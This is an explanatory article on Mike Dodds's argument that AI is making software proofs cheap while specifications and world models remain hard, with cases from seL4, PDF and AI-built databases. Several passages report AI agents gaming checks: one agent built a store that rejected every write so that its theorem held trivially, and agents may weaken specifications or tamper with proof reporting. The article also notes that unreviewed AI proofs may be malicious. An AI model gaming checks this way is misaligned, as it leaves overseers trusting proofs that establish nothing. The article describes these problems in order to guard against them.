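# Mike Dodds on the limits of formal methods in the age of AI

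## Who Mike Dodds is and what a software proof consists of

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing, building and checking software and hardware. The most demanding is formal verification, in which engineers prove that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. A test tries a program on one input, whereas a proof can cover all inputs. Engineers have produced such proofs for a few cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating-system kernels, but the work takes so much expert labour that nearly all software goes without. Mike Dodds, a computer scientist who has worked on software proofs for about twenty years, expects that AI will let people produce them with little labour. He doubts that this will be enough to verify most software, because most systems have no precise specification to prove anything against, and every proof also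 assumes that a model of the world and some components are correct, which nobody has proved.

Dodds took his doctorate at the University of York, spent four years as a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge and returned to York as a lecturer in 2012. He worked mainly on logics for concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and can interfere with each other's data. *Concurrent Abstract Predicates* (2010), a paper from his time at Cambridge, presents one such logic, which lets programmers reason about a shared data structure as though its parts did not overlap. In 2017 he joined Galois, an employee-owned research company in Portland, Oregon, that he has called an "R&D temp agency". Its clients include the US defence research agency DARPA and Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to his profile on Galois' website, he has led projects there on cryptographic code for AWS and on Daedalus,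 a language for writing safe parsers (programs that read a file format). He has also led work on two tools for the C programming language: CN, which combines testing with verification, and c2rust, which translates C into the newer language Rust.

Dodds has set out his views on the limits of formal methods mostly in a talk, three articles and a lecture. In *Proofs in the Wild*, a workshop talk in Berkeley in December 2024, he put cheap proofs under "what's close" and specifications and world models under "what's far". Galois published the three articles in 2025. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* (May) explains why most prospective clients end up without a verification project, and *Specifications Don't Exist* (July) explains why most systems have no precise specification to verify against. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (September) describes his experience of writing proofs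 with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. His lecture at the University of Washington on 16 April 2026 was titled *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* According to the abstract, the software most in need of verification may be AI systems themselves.

### The parts of a software proof

A software proof involves a program, a specification, a world model, the proof itself and a checker. The specification describes only some of what the program does, and Dodds compares it to a map in the Galois article on specifications. An everyday example is the Rust compiler's borrow checker, which enforces one short specification, that the program will not make memory errors. A program that passes may still do plenty of other things its author did not want.

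"World model" is Dodds's term for the formal description of everything the system relies on. A line of C has no effect until a compiler translates it and a processor runs the result, so a proof about C code needs a mathematical description of at least the language, and often the compiler and hardware too. The world model may also have to describe attackers, users and physics. These models take a lot of work. Cerberus, a highly accurate model of C, took several person-years of building, testing and discussion.

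Dodds illustrates how the parts fit together with an operating system that must keep data from flowing from high-security areas to low-security ones. The engineers tag each piece of data with a security level and describe every operation of the system in logic. Then they prove, one operation at a time, that none of them breaks the rule. If the rule also holds when the machine starts, it continues to hold. The engineers still have to decide what users might do and whether to include the hardware's behaviour in the model.

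People write the proof as code in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Much of the work comes before the final argument: choosing abstractions, stating what each internal function does, and finding invariants, which are conditions that stay true every time a loop runs. In Lean, people usually write short commands called tactics, each of which generates a piece of the full formal proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the result. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, and its logic is simple enough that other people can write their own kernels. The Lean (2026) website shows that people have written kernels in Rust and in Lean itself. Having several kernels gives some protection against a bug in any one of them.

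### Untrusted search and trusted checking

In the 2024 talk, Dodds drew these parts as a two-sided diagram. An untrusted search produces a candidate proof, and a trusted checker uses the specification and the world model to accept or reject it. For most of the history of proof assistants, people did the searching, and Dodds labeled the search box the "PSMGS cluster", short for Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students. Their search takes a lot of effort, depends partly on luck and is hard to audit, while checking takes little effort, is easy to audit and gives the same answer every time.

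The same division between proposing and checking appears across the field. A programmer adds types to a program and a type checker confirms that they are consistent, or an automatic tool proposes a whole program and a verifier checks it against a specification. The types or the program can come from any source.

An AI can therefore take over the search with little change to the tools. The checker's verdict depends on the proof and the statement, not on who or what wrote the proof, so an engineer can replace the graduate students with a language model and leave the checker alone. If the checker is sound, a wrong guess only wastes time. Lean also gives detailed error messages when it rejects a faulty proof, and in the Galois article on Claude Code, Dodds found that the agent could often use them to revise the proof until it passed. AI developers can use the same verdicts as a training signal,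 which was one of the reasons Dodds gave in 2024 for expecting fast progress. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* later reported that the company's AI had proved the theorem in Lean in about eleven days. Dodds (2025) had written in a January post on the social network Bluesky that programming-language research can solve AI's hardest problem, trusting the output, and that AI can solve that field's hardest problem, finding enough engineers who can use its tools.

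The swap still carries some risk. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which could tamper with the process that reports success.

For honest work, the manual recommends little more than looking for the double check mark that the editor shows beside a finished theorem. But a theorem still gets the mark if it relies on someone else's unfinished step, filled in with the placeholder "sorry". Asking Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem reveals this. Another tool, lean4checker, replays the stored proofs through the kernel. The strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sealed environment,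 replays it, and confirms that it proves that statement. Checking an AI prover's work therefore requires a stricter routine around the same kernel.

### A sorting function, specified badly and then well

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output is larger than a later one. A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. A proof assistant will correctly accept a proof of this. *Week 9*, a chapter of an online course that uses Lean, confirms in one line that the empty list counts as sorted.

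Demanding an output of the same length rules out the empty list but not much else. University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a course slide, has a loop that writes 1 into the first position of an array, 2 into the second, and so on. The result has the right length and is in perfect order, and the original data are gone. One could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Even then, given [3, 1, 3], the function might return [1, 1, 3], which is in order, has three items and contains no number that was not there before. The specification has to require that each number occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, or in other words that the output be a permutation of the input:

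> For every list xs, sort(xs) is in order, and sort(xs) is a permutation of xs.

This is still too weak for some purposes. A user who sorts a table of people by surname may want those with the same surname to stay in their earlier order, which requires another condition.

*Week 9* also contains a proof that insertion sort meets the two-part specification. Insertion sort sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first item where it belongs. The proof requires that inserting an item into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and that the new list is a permutation of the old one with the item added. An empty list is in order and is a permutation of itself. Each insertion preserves both properties, so they hold for lists of any length.

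Once the kernel has accepted this proof, the checker guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms for every possible list, tested or not. It would give the same guarantee for the empty-list function under the weaker specification, which required only that the output be in order. The checker cannot tell whether a specification matches what its author intended. The Lean manual treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of the theorem as separate questions, and even under its strictest procedure, a person must check that the theorem states what was intended.

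The empty-list problem is easy to spot in a specification for sorting, but the same mistake is harder to see in larger specifications. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, examined a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and verified. They had agents write a small test for each algorithm and then prove, from the specification, that the test always succeeds. The test for sorting runs the function on [3, 1, 2], and the proof must show that the result can only be [1, 2, 3]. If the specification requires only that the result be in order, no such proof exists, because the result could also be the empty list.

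The specifications for 8 of the 52 algorithms had gaps. The one for a hash table (a structure for storing and looking up items) allowed the insert operation to report failure every time, even with space left in the table. The one for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, constrained little beyond array sizes and a few boundary values, so wrong answers satisfied it. Code with a weak specification may still be correct, but its proof establishes less than a reader would assume. The agents repaired the gaps over several rounds, with criticism from the two researchers. Swamy and Lahiri caution that tests this small may have missed gaps in the other 44 specifications.

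Even a theorem that captures what users care about most can leave something out. According to the Lean website, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem shown there is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, if the data fit within a size limit. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that any file gets smaller.

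### The tools that industry uses

Much of the formal methods work in industry involves no proof assistant. Dodds lists three kinds of tools that companies use: fully automated program analysis, model checking, and what he calls "white glove" verification, in which experts write the proofs. They differ mainly in how much generality they trade for automation.

Automated analysis aims to remove one category of bug from a very large body of code. Meta's tool Infer checks for memory errors, and the AWS tools Tiros and Zelkova check for mistakes in how customers have configured their cloud services. These tools can analyze millions of lines of code, and ordinary engineers can run them. Many of them depend on SMT solvers, programs that automatically answer questions written in a restricted logical language. Dodds writes in the Galois article on Claude Code that AWS runs one a billion times a day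 as part of the security controls on its storage service. The tradeoff is that the tools check only narrow properties, and they raise false alarms and miss real bugs.

Model checking suits something small that must be exactly right, such as the arithmetic unit of a processor or a single encryption routine. The engineer encodes it as a logical formula, and a solver automatically checks every case. This requires fewer hand-written specifications of internal parts. But it soon stops working as the system grows, unless someone can first reduce the system to a small model, as engineers do with communication protocols.

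White-glove verification handles mid-sized, self-contained systems such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. It gives the highest confidence of the three and can establish deep properties, because a proof assistant can express almost any mathematics. But verifying each line of code takes a lot of expert work, and changing the code later takes as much again. Experts are also scarce. Dodds guessed in 2024, with low confidence, that fewer than 1,000 engineers in US industry worked mainly on proofs.

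Of the limits on formal verification, AI therefore affects cost most directly, because an AI that writes proofs takes over the expert's search. Two other limits remain however good the search becomes. Somebody has to state precisely what the system should do, and few systems are as easy to specify as a sorting function. The world model can also differ from the real hardware, users and attackers, in which case a proof that is valid for the model may not hold for the system people run.

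## The cost of proof, from the seL4 kernel to proofs written by AI

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof in Isabelle that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. The team also published detailed records of the work, which show what a software proof costs when people write it.

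### seL4 in lines and person-years

Published figures for the size of the proof differ because they count different things. Klein (2009) reported 8,700 lines of C and two stages of proof, of 110,000 and 55,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof per line of C. The more common figure of 200,000 lines also covers the framework, libraries and generated proofs, and gives a ratio of 23. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives 8,500 lines of C, which makes little difference. The proof left out the code that starts the machine, which matters more. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines, which raises the ratio from 23 to 27.

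The proof took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into research, tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so even the proof work specific to seL4 took five times as much labour as building it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) puts the cost of kernel and proof together at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of about $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification that demands much less proof. seL4 was cheap by comparison, but few companies build software to that grade.

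Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are conditions that every kernel operation must preserve. The first stage of the proof, which connects the specification to a detailed design, took eight of the 11 person-years, and the team spent 80% of that stage on invariants. One invariant is that if anyone holds the right to reply to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of them complex and most of them interrelated. Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long would take about four times the work.

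Because the invariants are interrelated, changes also take a lot of work to verify. Small optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and a new system call that combined existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to re-prove. But when the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, the building took several person-months and the re-proving took one and a half to two person-years. The change that took the most work for its size was a new single-use permission to answer a message. It changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year because the kernel now had to create and delete these permissions on the fly, which broke many existing invariants.

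In return, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. The second stage of the proof, which covers the C code, had uncovered 144 defects in it, compared with 16 found through earlier use. The proofs have kept growing with the kernel, and Heiser puts them at well over a million lines. They now cover several properties on several kinds of hardware, and Andronick (2019) wrote in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* that there is no such thing as "the seL4 proof".

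Some proofs survive code changes better. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill describe Galois' proofs of cryptographic code for AWS, which run again on every change and often pass without repair. They call this necessary for adoption in production. It works while the changes are small, but *Proofs Should Repair Themselves*, also from Galois, explains that once programmers restructure the code beyond a certain point, an expert has to rebuild the inside of the proof by hand, even if the new code has no defects. A company that buys a proof therefore also has to pay to maintain it.

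### The break-even line

Dodds uses costs like these to explain why so few companies commission proofs. A project makes sense for a client only if its benefits outweigh its costs, which include staff, training and delay as well as money. In the Galois article on selling formal methods, he describes potential clients as "somewhat rational" about this tradeoff and says that most of his sales conversations did not turn up a project that would help the client. He doubts the popular explanation that engineers are conservative or have never heard of the tools. seL4 and the verified C compiler CompCert show that such proofs are possible, but they were research projects, and no client had to decide they were worth paying for.

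Worse still, a theorem-proving project delivers little until someone proves the main theorem, and a client with a modest budget might get only some definitions for the money. A few tests, by contrast, can find bugs on the first day. It is also hard to predict how much work a proof will take. For AWS's cryptographic library LibCrypto, Galois proved the core theorems first for a fixed set of key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two versions look almost the same, but the second took nearly as much work as the first.

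Many clients also value correctness less than researchers expect. One maker of high-assurance systems told a colleague of Dodds's that it did not win or lose sales on reliability or security. But it did care about compliance testing, because it could not sell its product without passing the tests and its engineers were writing millions of them by hand. Other clients had so few tests that writing more would have been a better use of money than proofs. So proofs are mostly written for code such as LibCrypto, which experts had already audited for years and where a remaining bug could do great damage.

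Dodds gives no counts, and one person's sales calls are limited evidence. Still, the people on those calls were interested enough to talk to a formal methods company, so the average software team probably sees even less reason to buy a proof.

More proof projects would be worth doing if proofs were either cheaper or more useful to the client. In May 2025 Dodds thought making them more useful might be easier in some ways. By September he had evidence that AI could make them cheaper.

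### Formalizing a paper with Claude Code

Dodds had already tried some AI models trained to prove individual Lean theorems, and none of them helped much. Besides proving stated theorems, he had to decide which concepts the theory needed, express them in Lean, break large theorems into smaller ones and work out why Lean had rejected something. One theorem turned out to be false because of a data type he had chosen earlier, and fixing this meant rewriting many of the definitions and proofs around a different type. This work looked to him more like software engineering than mathematics, so he tried a coding agent.

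The test was to formalize *Deny-Guarantee Reasoning*, a 2009 paper he wrote with three colleagues and had largely forgotten, as he describes in the Galois article on Claude Code. The paper models programs that start several threads and wait for them to finish. Each thread has permissions that control what it may do, and the paper's logic lets the programmer prove that threads obey them.

Dodds started from an empty repository. He had Claude Code convert the paper and its technical report to plain text and write a plan for the whole formalization. He then told the agent to work through the plan one stage at a time. It had to state each theorem first, with "sorry" as a placeholder for the proof, and prove it in a later step. Dodds wrote almost no Lean himself. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean, of which about 1,232 were proof.

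He sorted the results into five kinds. In occasional "miracles", the agent got a large, complex task right on the first try. Typically it made slow progress, with a first attempt that went in the right direction but needed one or more rounds of correction. Fairly often it thrashed, repeatedly trying similar fixes, in many cases after a change to a core type that affected much of the code. It also failed to correct a few shallow mistakes, mostly in syntax, where Lean's error messages are less informative.

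The fifth kind, "deep persistent mistakes", was rare but did the most damage. The agent misunderstood a concept, Lean reported no error, and Dodds did not notice. The agent then wrote the misunderstanding into code comments and relied on them in later steps. Finding and removing such a mistake took a long time and required an expert.

Dodds judged that these mistakes had probably made the project take longer than it would have by hand. Nobody formalized the same paper without AI for comparison, so this was an estimate. An agent plan cost between $20 and $100 a month, so the main resource the project used was his own time, including waits of five to ten minutes for each request.

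He also trusted the result less than an expert's work, even though Lean had checked every theorem. He wrote that more than 60% of the code consisted of definitions, though his own line counts suggest a little over half. As with a specification, Lean cannot check whether the definitions match the paper's intended meaning. If the agent had defined permissions so loosely that every thread was allowed to do everything, the theorem that threads obey their permissions would be easy to prove. Lean would accept it, but it would not apply to the system in the paper. Dodds took some comfort in the definitions looking plausible and being consistent enough to prove things about. To be certain, someone would have to audit all of them, which he expected to be arduous.

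Even so, the experiment surprised him enough that he forecast a future in which theorem proving is "cheap, abundant, and automatic". Claude Code had not been designed for this work, and a small add-on that let it inspect the state of a proof had made it noticeably better. AI agents were also quickly becoming able to handle longer tasks.

### Mathematics in 2026

The estimate that AI was slower than working by hand was out of date within a year, when Anthropic ran the eleven-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dodds had supervised every stage of a 2,535-line project. In the Fermat project, according to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Teams of Claude agents wrote everything else, about 13 million lines containing 29,511 theorems. On the morning of the fifth day, the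 agents allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of one major step, but they finished it that evening.

The agents followed the published proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, used Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London led one of these projects, and The Next Web reported that he holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's code and ran the standard checking tool on it. Anthropic had also used two independent checkers. This was a sensible precaution, because in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits later exploited a bug in Lean, since patched, to get a bogus proof of the theorem marked as correct.

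Readers can trust the Fermat result without auditing its 13 million lines, although Dodds thought his own much smaller formalization needed an audit. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can check that the Lean statement means this, and the proof checker verifies that the statement follows from the axioms. If an agent defines an intermediate concept badly, the proof may fail or take longer, but the mistake cannot make a sound checker accept a false conclusion. Other theorems need more definitions to state, but mathematicians usually agree on those too.

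The formalization of *Deny-Guarantee Reasoning* had no such short statement at the top. Its definitions of threads, permissions and program steps were part of the result, so an error in any of them could change what the theorems meant. Most software is closer to this case. A theorem about a database has to state how the database should handle missing values, duplicate rows and division by zero, and the statement can be wrong about any of these.

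### Verified software in 2026

The results for software are smaller than those in mathematics, but the fall in cost is similar. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a program and its proof together. They tested it on key-value stores, databases that hold each item under a name and keep copies on several machines. These are hard to get right because messages between the machines can arrive in many orders. For a published specification called Chapar, the system produced a store and a proof in 10 hours for $148. The original proof had taken experts 9 to 12 months. Across seven specifications, the average was 6.8 hours and $106.

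Two off-the-shelf agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each succeeded on only two of the seven with the same instructions and budget. They tended to write the program first, try to prove it correct afterwards and get stuck. The new system checked partial proofs as it went and could go back and change the design. In its first attempt at Chapar, it kept all of a machine's data in one large object, and the proof stalled because every argument had to cover every item at once. It then gave each item its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per item.

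Six months later, *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) described a database engine, built by Claude agents, that answers queries in a large subset of SQL, the standard database language. The AI work cost $1,229. The engine has about 104,000 lines, 68% of them specification and proof, which leaves some 33,000 lines of ordinary code at about four cents each. seL4 cost $362 a line, nearly 10,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair, because the GenDB-V figure leaves out the researchers' own work on the specification and the checking system, and a kernel is harder to verify line for line, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The engine also ran a standard set of queries faster than two established databases, DuckDB and Umbra.

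Lao and Trummer also examined programs from an earlier AI system, run with the same model, that tested its code but did not prove it correct. The programs gave wrong answers for 16 of 28 types of query. One assumed that no order would have more than 64 lines and failed on an order with 70. The tests used during its development had not caught the error, whereas a proof had to cover every order the database allowed.

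Both projects took precautions against the kind of mistake that Dodds lost so much time to. Lao and Trummer did not let the agents write or change the specification, because an agent might misunderstand SQL or weaken the requirement to make the proof easier. The agents could define whatever they liked inside their own code, but the result had to meet the fixed specification. The system for key-value stores had a similar rule and an extra audit. In a test without the audit, an agent once produced a store whose acceptance check rejected every write, so the theorem held trivially because it applied only to accepted writes.

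For new software with a precise specification, Dodds's forecast had largely come true about a year after he made it. It is less clear how well this carries over to companies' existing software. In both projects, the AI could choose a design that suited the proof. When Agarwal and colleagues made their system settle on a program before starting the proof, it succeeded in most runs for only one of the seven specifications. A company that wants a proof about its existing C code is in a similar position unless it lets the AI rewrite the code.

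Re-proving after a change also looks much cheaper, at least for some changes. The database engine went through 16 versions, each with a complete proof, at an average of less than $80 a version. But these versions only made the engine faster, without changing the specification. The most expensive changes to seL4 added new behaviour, so the team had to revise the specification as well as the proof.

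If seL4 is a guide, writing a specification can take much less work than the proof. The seL4 team spent about four person-months on the main specification and 11 person-years on the proof, so an AI prover could have saved most of the labour. But the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes to the specification, many because of design mistakes, and the verifiers worked through such changes with the kernel's designers. An AI can find such problems faster, but someone still has to decide what the system should do.

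Both of the 2026 projects also chose systems whose behaviour people had already described in detail. The database researchers worked from the documentation of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and left out some features of SQL. For key-value stores, a published formal specification already existed to use as a model. Even there, the seven specifications did not cover adding machines to the system, recovering from faults or keeping logs. Agarwal and colleagues call writing the specification "the largest open problem".

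## The attempt to specify PDF, and why most software has no specification

Dodds thinks most software, unlike a key-value store or an SQL database, has no precise description to start from. In the Galois article on specifications, he contrasts verification projects that are merely expensive with ones that nobody knows how to start.

Building a verified version of the GCC compiler would be expensive but feasible. Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert, a verified C compiler, so researchers know what to prove and roughly how. Dodds imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it verifies every line of GCC within a year. Governments could fill warehouses with mathematicians, and he bets the work would cost less than one phase of Marvel films, which he puts at $2.2 to $2.4 billion.

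Mathematicians could not prove a web browser correct, because nobody can state formally what a browser is. The same is true of a word processor, and even of PDF, the document format. Dodds thinks there is reason to believe that nobody can write precise and coherent specifications for these, at least not without a lot of new computer science, rather than that people just haven't got round to it.

### Five marks of a useful specification

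According to Dodds, the most useful specifications tend to have five characteristics:

- They are mathematically clean, so a few fairly simple notions are enough to write them down.
- They are easy to reason about, whether by intuition or with a tool.
- They are encapsulated. A clear boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and the specification describes what happens there.
- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
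- They are stable, and change little as the system evolves.

A compiler does well on all five. The machine code it produces must behave as the source program does. Programmers and compiler writers agree on this requirement, and it stays the same when someone adds a new optimization. Dodds calls such systems naturally formalizable, and he also includes cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels. These are also the systems where formal verification has succeeded, which makes them a poor guide to other software. He adds in a footnote that they look natural only because researchers spent half a century inventing ways to specify them, so other systems might join the group with more research.

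A browser is hard to specify because it runs programs written by strangers, its makers keep adding features, and much of what users want from it, such as a page that looks right, has no simple mathematical form. In his 2024 talk, Dodds ranked systems by how hard they are to specify, from cryptographic algorithms and operating systems through document formats, nuclear reactors and web browsers to general conversational AI. He knew of industrial examples only at the first two levels.

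### Slide decks and 7,000-page documents

Developers write informal specifications. Dodds lists design documents, user stories, tests and, especially in the US government, slide decks. For an old system, the code itself may be the specification, so any change counts as a violation. Each covers part of the system, and they do not match each other.

When Dodds asks clients for the specification of a giant system, they may give him a two-slide PowerPoint deck or 7,000 pages of requirements in semi-structured prose. In either case, once verification begins, the engineers report that the system does one thing and the document implies another, and the client answers that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed it six months ago. A proof against such a document would fail because of behaviour nobody wants to fix.

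Writing a new specification with the client is not much easier. Dodds asks whether the system should allow a certain behaviour, which the client has never thought about. He explains that allowing it would also permit something else, but the client doesn't know about that either and asks how long this will take. Dodds has come to think that a formal specification requires a view of the whole system that its engineers typically lack and, more importantly, do not need. An informal document can leave unusual cases open, or even be wrong about them, and still help colleagues build the system. Most systems therefore follow a coherent specification for some core functions, but outside that core it is unclear what they should do or whether anyone should care.

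These dialogues paraphrase Dodds's sales calls. A better documented case comes from cryptography, one of the fields best suited to verification. Even there, the interface around a cipher may be hard to specify when the cipher itself is easy. *Model-Based Compliance Testing of PKCS#11 Providers*, a 2020 Galois report that Dodds lists among his publications, concerns a standard for how programs call cryptographic libraries. The base document describes about 50 functions in over 100 pages, yet libraries from different vendors do not always work together, and new versions of the standard have introduced new ambiguities.

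### What happened with PDF

PDF looked like a more promising case than a browser. Parsers are on Dodds's list of naturally formalizable systems, the format has a well-maintained standard, and researchers can collect millions of example files. Security was also a practical reason to try. In *Parsing and Understanding in a Messy World*, Dodds (2024) described parsers as a system's immune system because they stand between untrusted data and the rest of the system. He traced many security vulnerabilities to flaws in parsers. Galois spent several years on PDF under SafeDocs, a DARPA program on document security. It worked closely with the PDF Association, the industry body that coordinates the standard.

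The current standard, PDF 2.0, is 1,000 pages of English and took over nine years to produce, according to Galois' *Room for Disagreement*. About 60 programs display PDF files. Their developers have a strong incentive to make them open every file, because a user whose file won't open is likely to blame the PDF reader rather than the program that made the file. Every PDF reader therefore repairs malformed files, each in a slightly different way.

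*Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench* (Menon and Woods, 2023) gives an idea of how often this matters. The two Galois researchers built a tool for comparing parsers and used it to run 20 of them on 1,040,628 PDF files. For a sample of 10,000 files, they also compared the pages drawn by two programs, MuPDF and pdftoppm. The pages differed significantly for 422 files, about 4%, mostly because of wrongly labeled fonts in the files.

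Dodds describes a much larger grey area. In a big collection, some files are known to be bad because somebody built them to trigger a vulnerability, and others are known to be good because they follow the standard closely. Nobody can tell whether the rest, which are the majority, are good or bad. The team drew this as a diagram with a large shapeless middle and named it the "potato of doom". The two findings are compatible, since a file can break the standard and still look the same in both programs. Users can therefore mostly ignore the problem, but a formal specification has to classify every file. Attackers also look for inputs that programs handle differently. Menon and Woods mention a web request with contradictory headers that passed an outer gateway and leaked files from the internal network because two programs interpreted it differently.

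Ordinary tools for describing formats cannot express PDF. One part of a file may determine how to read another, as when a number gives the count of items that follow, and a program may have to read the file several times. Galois built the Daedalus language to handle this. An engineer writes a definition of the format, and Daedalus generates a parser from it. The definition also determines, for every possible file, whether it belongs to the format.

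Writing the definition exposed gaps in the standard. PDF allows small images inside a page's content, and programs may write an image's properties with full names or abbreviations, such as Width or W. A Galois engineer who was formalizing this part wanted to simplify the definition by treating the two names as one property, but no version of the standard, going back to the first in 1993, had a rule for files that contain both with different values. Galois made a test file with eight images that mixed the two forms, and six prominent viewers did not all display it the same way.

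Formalization had exposed the question, but the PDF Association's working group had the authority to answer it, and several fixes were reasonable. The standard already forbade repeating a property, so the group could have declared such files invalid. It could also have used the last value, as many formal theories do for repeated updates. After some discussion, it decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. The Galois engineers concluded that elegance matters less in such a choice than staying close to what existing programs do and keeping the rule simple enough to add to the others.

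By the end of SafeDocs, Galois had a formal definition of PDF that, in Dodds's judgment, neither described what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. He also saw no clear route to a more rigorous version that people would accept. The two aims conflict. A definition that follows the standard strictly will reject files that every reader opens. One that copies the readers' behavior will require choosing among dozens of different ways of repairing files, and will turn some of the readers' bugs into requirements.

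The project was still useful. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024) report in *Daedalus* that testers tried to break a number of PDF parsers and found defects in every one except the reference parser Galois had built with the PDF Association. SafeDocs also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable definition of the objects a PDF file can contain. According to the PDF Association's *SafeDocs' latest research into securing PDF* (2021), the model covered 514 kinds of object and represented most of the standard. But because it is derived from the standard, it cannot define what PDF software should do where the standard has no rule.

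It is harder to tell whether the missing agreement is impossible or just very laborious. Dodds writes that PDF "does not exist" as a category anyone could formalize, but the working group did settle the inline-image question once someone had raised it. HTML, the language of web pages, is a more encouraging precedent. Willison (2024) quotes the browser developer Andreas Kling, who says the standard for parsing HTML is so detailed that anyone who follows it will get a parser that works on the real web. Because a huge number of web pages are malformed, the standard also has to cover how to repair them. It is written in prose and deals with only one part of a browser. Still, it suggests that competing developers can agree on how to treat bad input if they are willing to settle it case by case, and that Dodds's claim holds better for today's PDF than for formats in general.

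### Why a better prover does not supply the specification

Dodds writes in the Galois article that "even Claude can't tell us what to want". An AI could do much of the work of formalizing a format, but it could not have looked up whether Width or W should take precedence, because no answer existed.

He returned to the problem in his April 2026 lecture at the University of Washington. According to *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), an unofficial summary, he warned that an AI that writes its own specification is marking its own homework. If the AI has misunderstood the request, both the code and the specification can contain the same mistake. The proof still succeeds, because it shows only that the code matches the specification. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues for a similar reason that tests of AI mathematicians should grade the formal statement instead of the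 proof.

People therefore have to read the specification, and it may be long. According to the lecture summary, seL4's specification is 5,000 lines and its C code is about 9,000, so reading the specification instead of the code saves less than half the lines. In the article on selling formal methods, also from Galois, Dodds admits that he has not read seL4's formal model in detail, and he guesses that most people who use the kernel have not either.

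The line count understates the saving, because a specification can stay the same while the code changes. After checking the fixed specification of Lao and Trummer's database engine once, a reader did not need to read any later versions of the engine's code. But the saving depends on stability, one of Dodds's five marks, which his clients' systems often lack.

A member of the lecture audience also pointed out that people often find errors in a specification while struggling with the proof. A statement that is surprisingly easy to prove is probably too weak, and one that is impossible to prove doesn't match the code. People lose this feedback when AI does the proving and they only write specifications. Work on the seL4 proof led to many changes in the specification, which suggests that the loss could be serious.

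Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects the feedback to continue. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, he describes a designer stating a property and an AI turning it into a formal statement. The AI then either proves the statement or finds that it needs revision. This process catches statements that are impossible to prove. It helps less with statements that are too easy to prove, because an AI that succeeds at once just reports success, whereas a person who had set aside a month for the proof would become suspicious. Verifiers can check for these statements in a separate step, as Swamy and Lahiri did with small tests and the key-value store project did with an audit. But the researchers had to think of these extra checks, whereas people who write proofs by hand get the warning as they work.

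### Who could write the missing specifications

Kleppmann (2025) is more optimistic about specifications than Dodds. In *Prediction*, he expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He agrees that the challenge will move to the specification, but he counts this as progress because writing a specification is far easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. seL4 supports his view, since its specification took a small fraction of the work that its proof did. But seL4 is a microkernel, one of the systems that Dodds considers naturally formalizable, so the comparison gives no estimate for a browser, which nobody has finished specifying.

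De Moura proposes using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. A person and an AI write the simple program together, then the AI writes an efficient version and proves that the two are equivalent. Insertion sort, for example, could specify a faster sorting routine. The method spares people from writing logical formulas, and it should work wherever they can agree on the simple program. For PDF, about 60 existing programs could serve as the specification, but they disagree with one another. De Moura accepts that formal specifications do not settle who decides what "correct" means, though he thinks they make the question explicit.

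AI can also draft specifications from what people have already written. Galois' *AI + formal methods* advertises a service that turns unstructured documents, policies and vulnerability reports into formal specifications for checking networks. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* describes an earlier design in which a language model proposes specifications and a separate engine checks that they are consistent with each other. The user then chooses between versions or answers questions in plain language. With such a tool, the client who had never thought about some odd case could learn of it early without paying an expert to find it, but would still have to decide what should happen.

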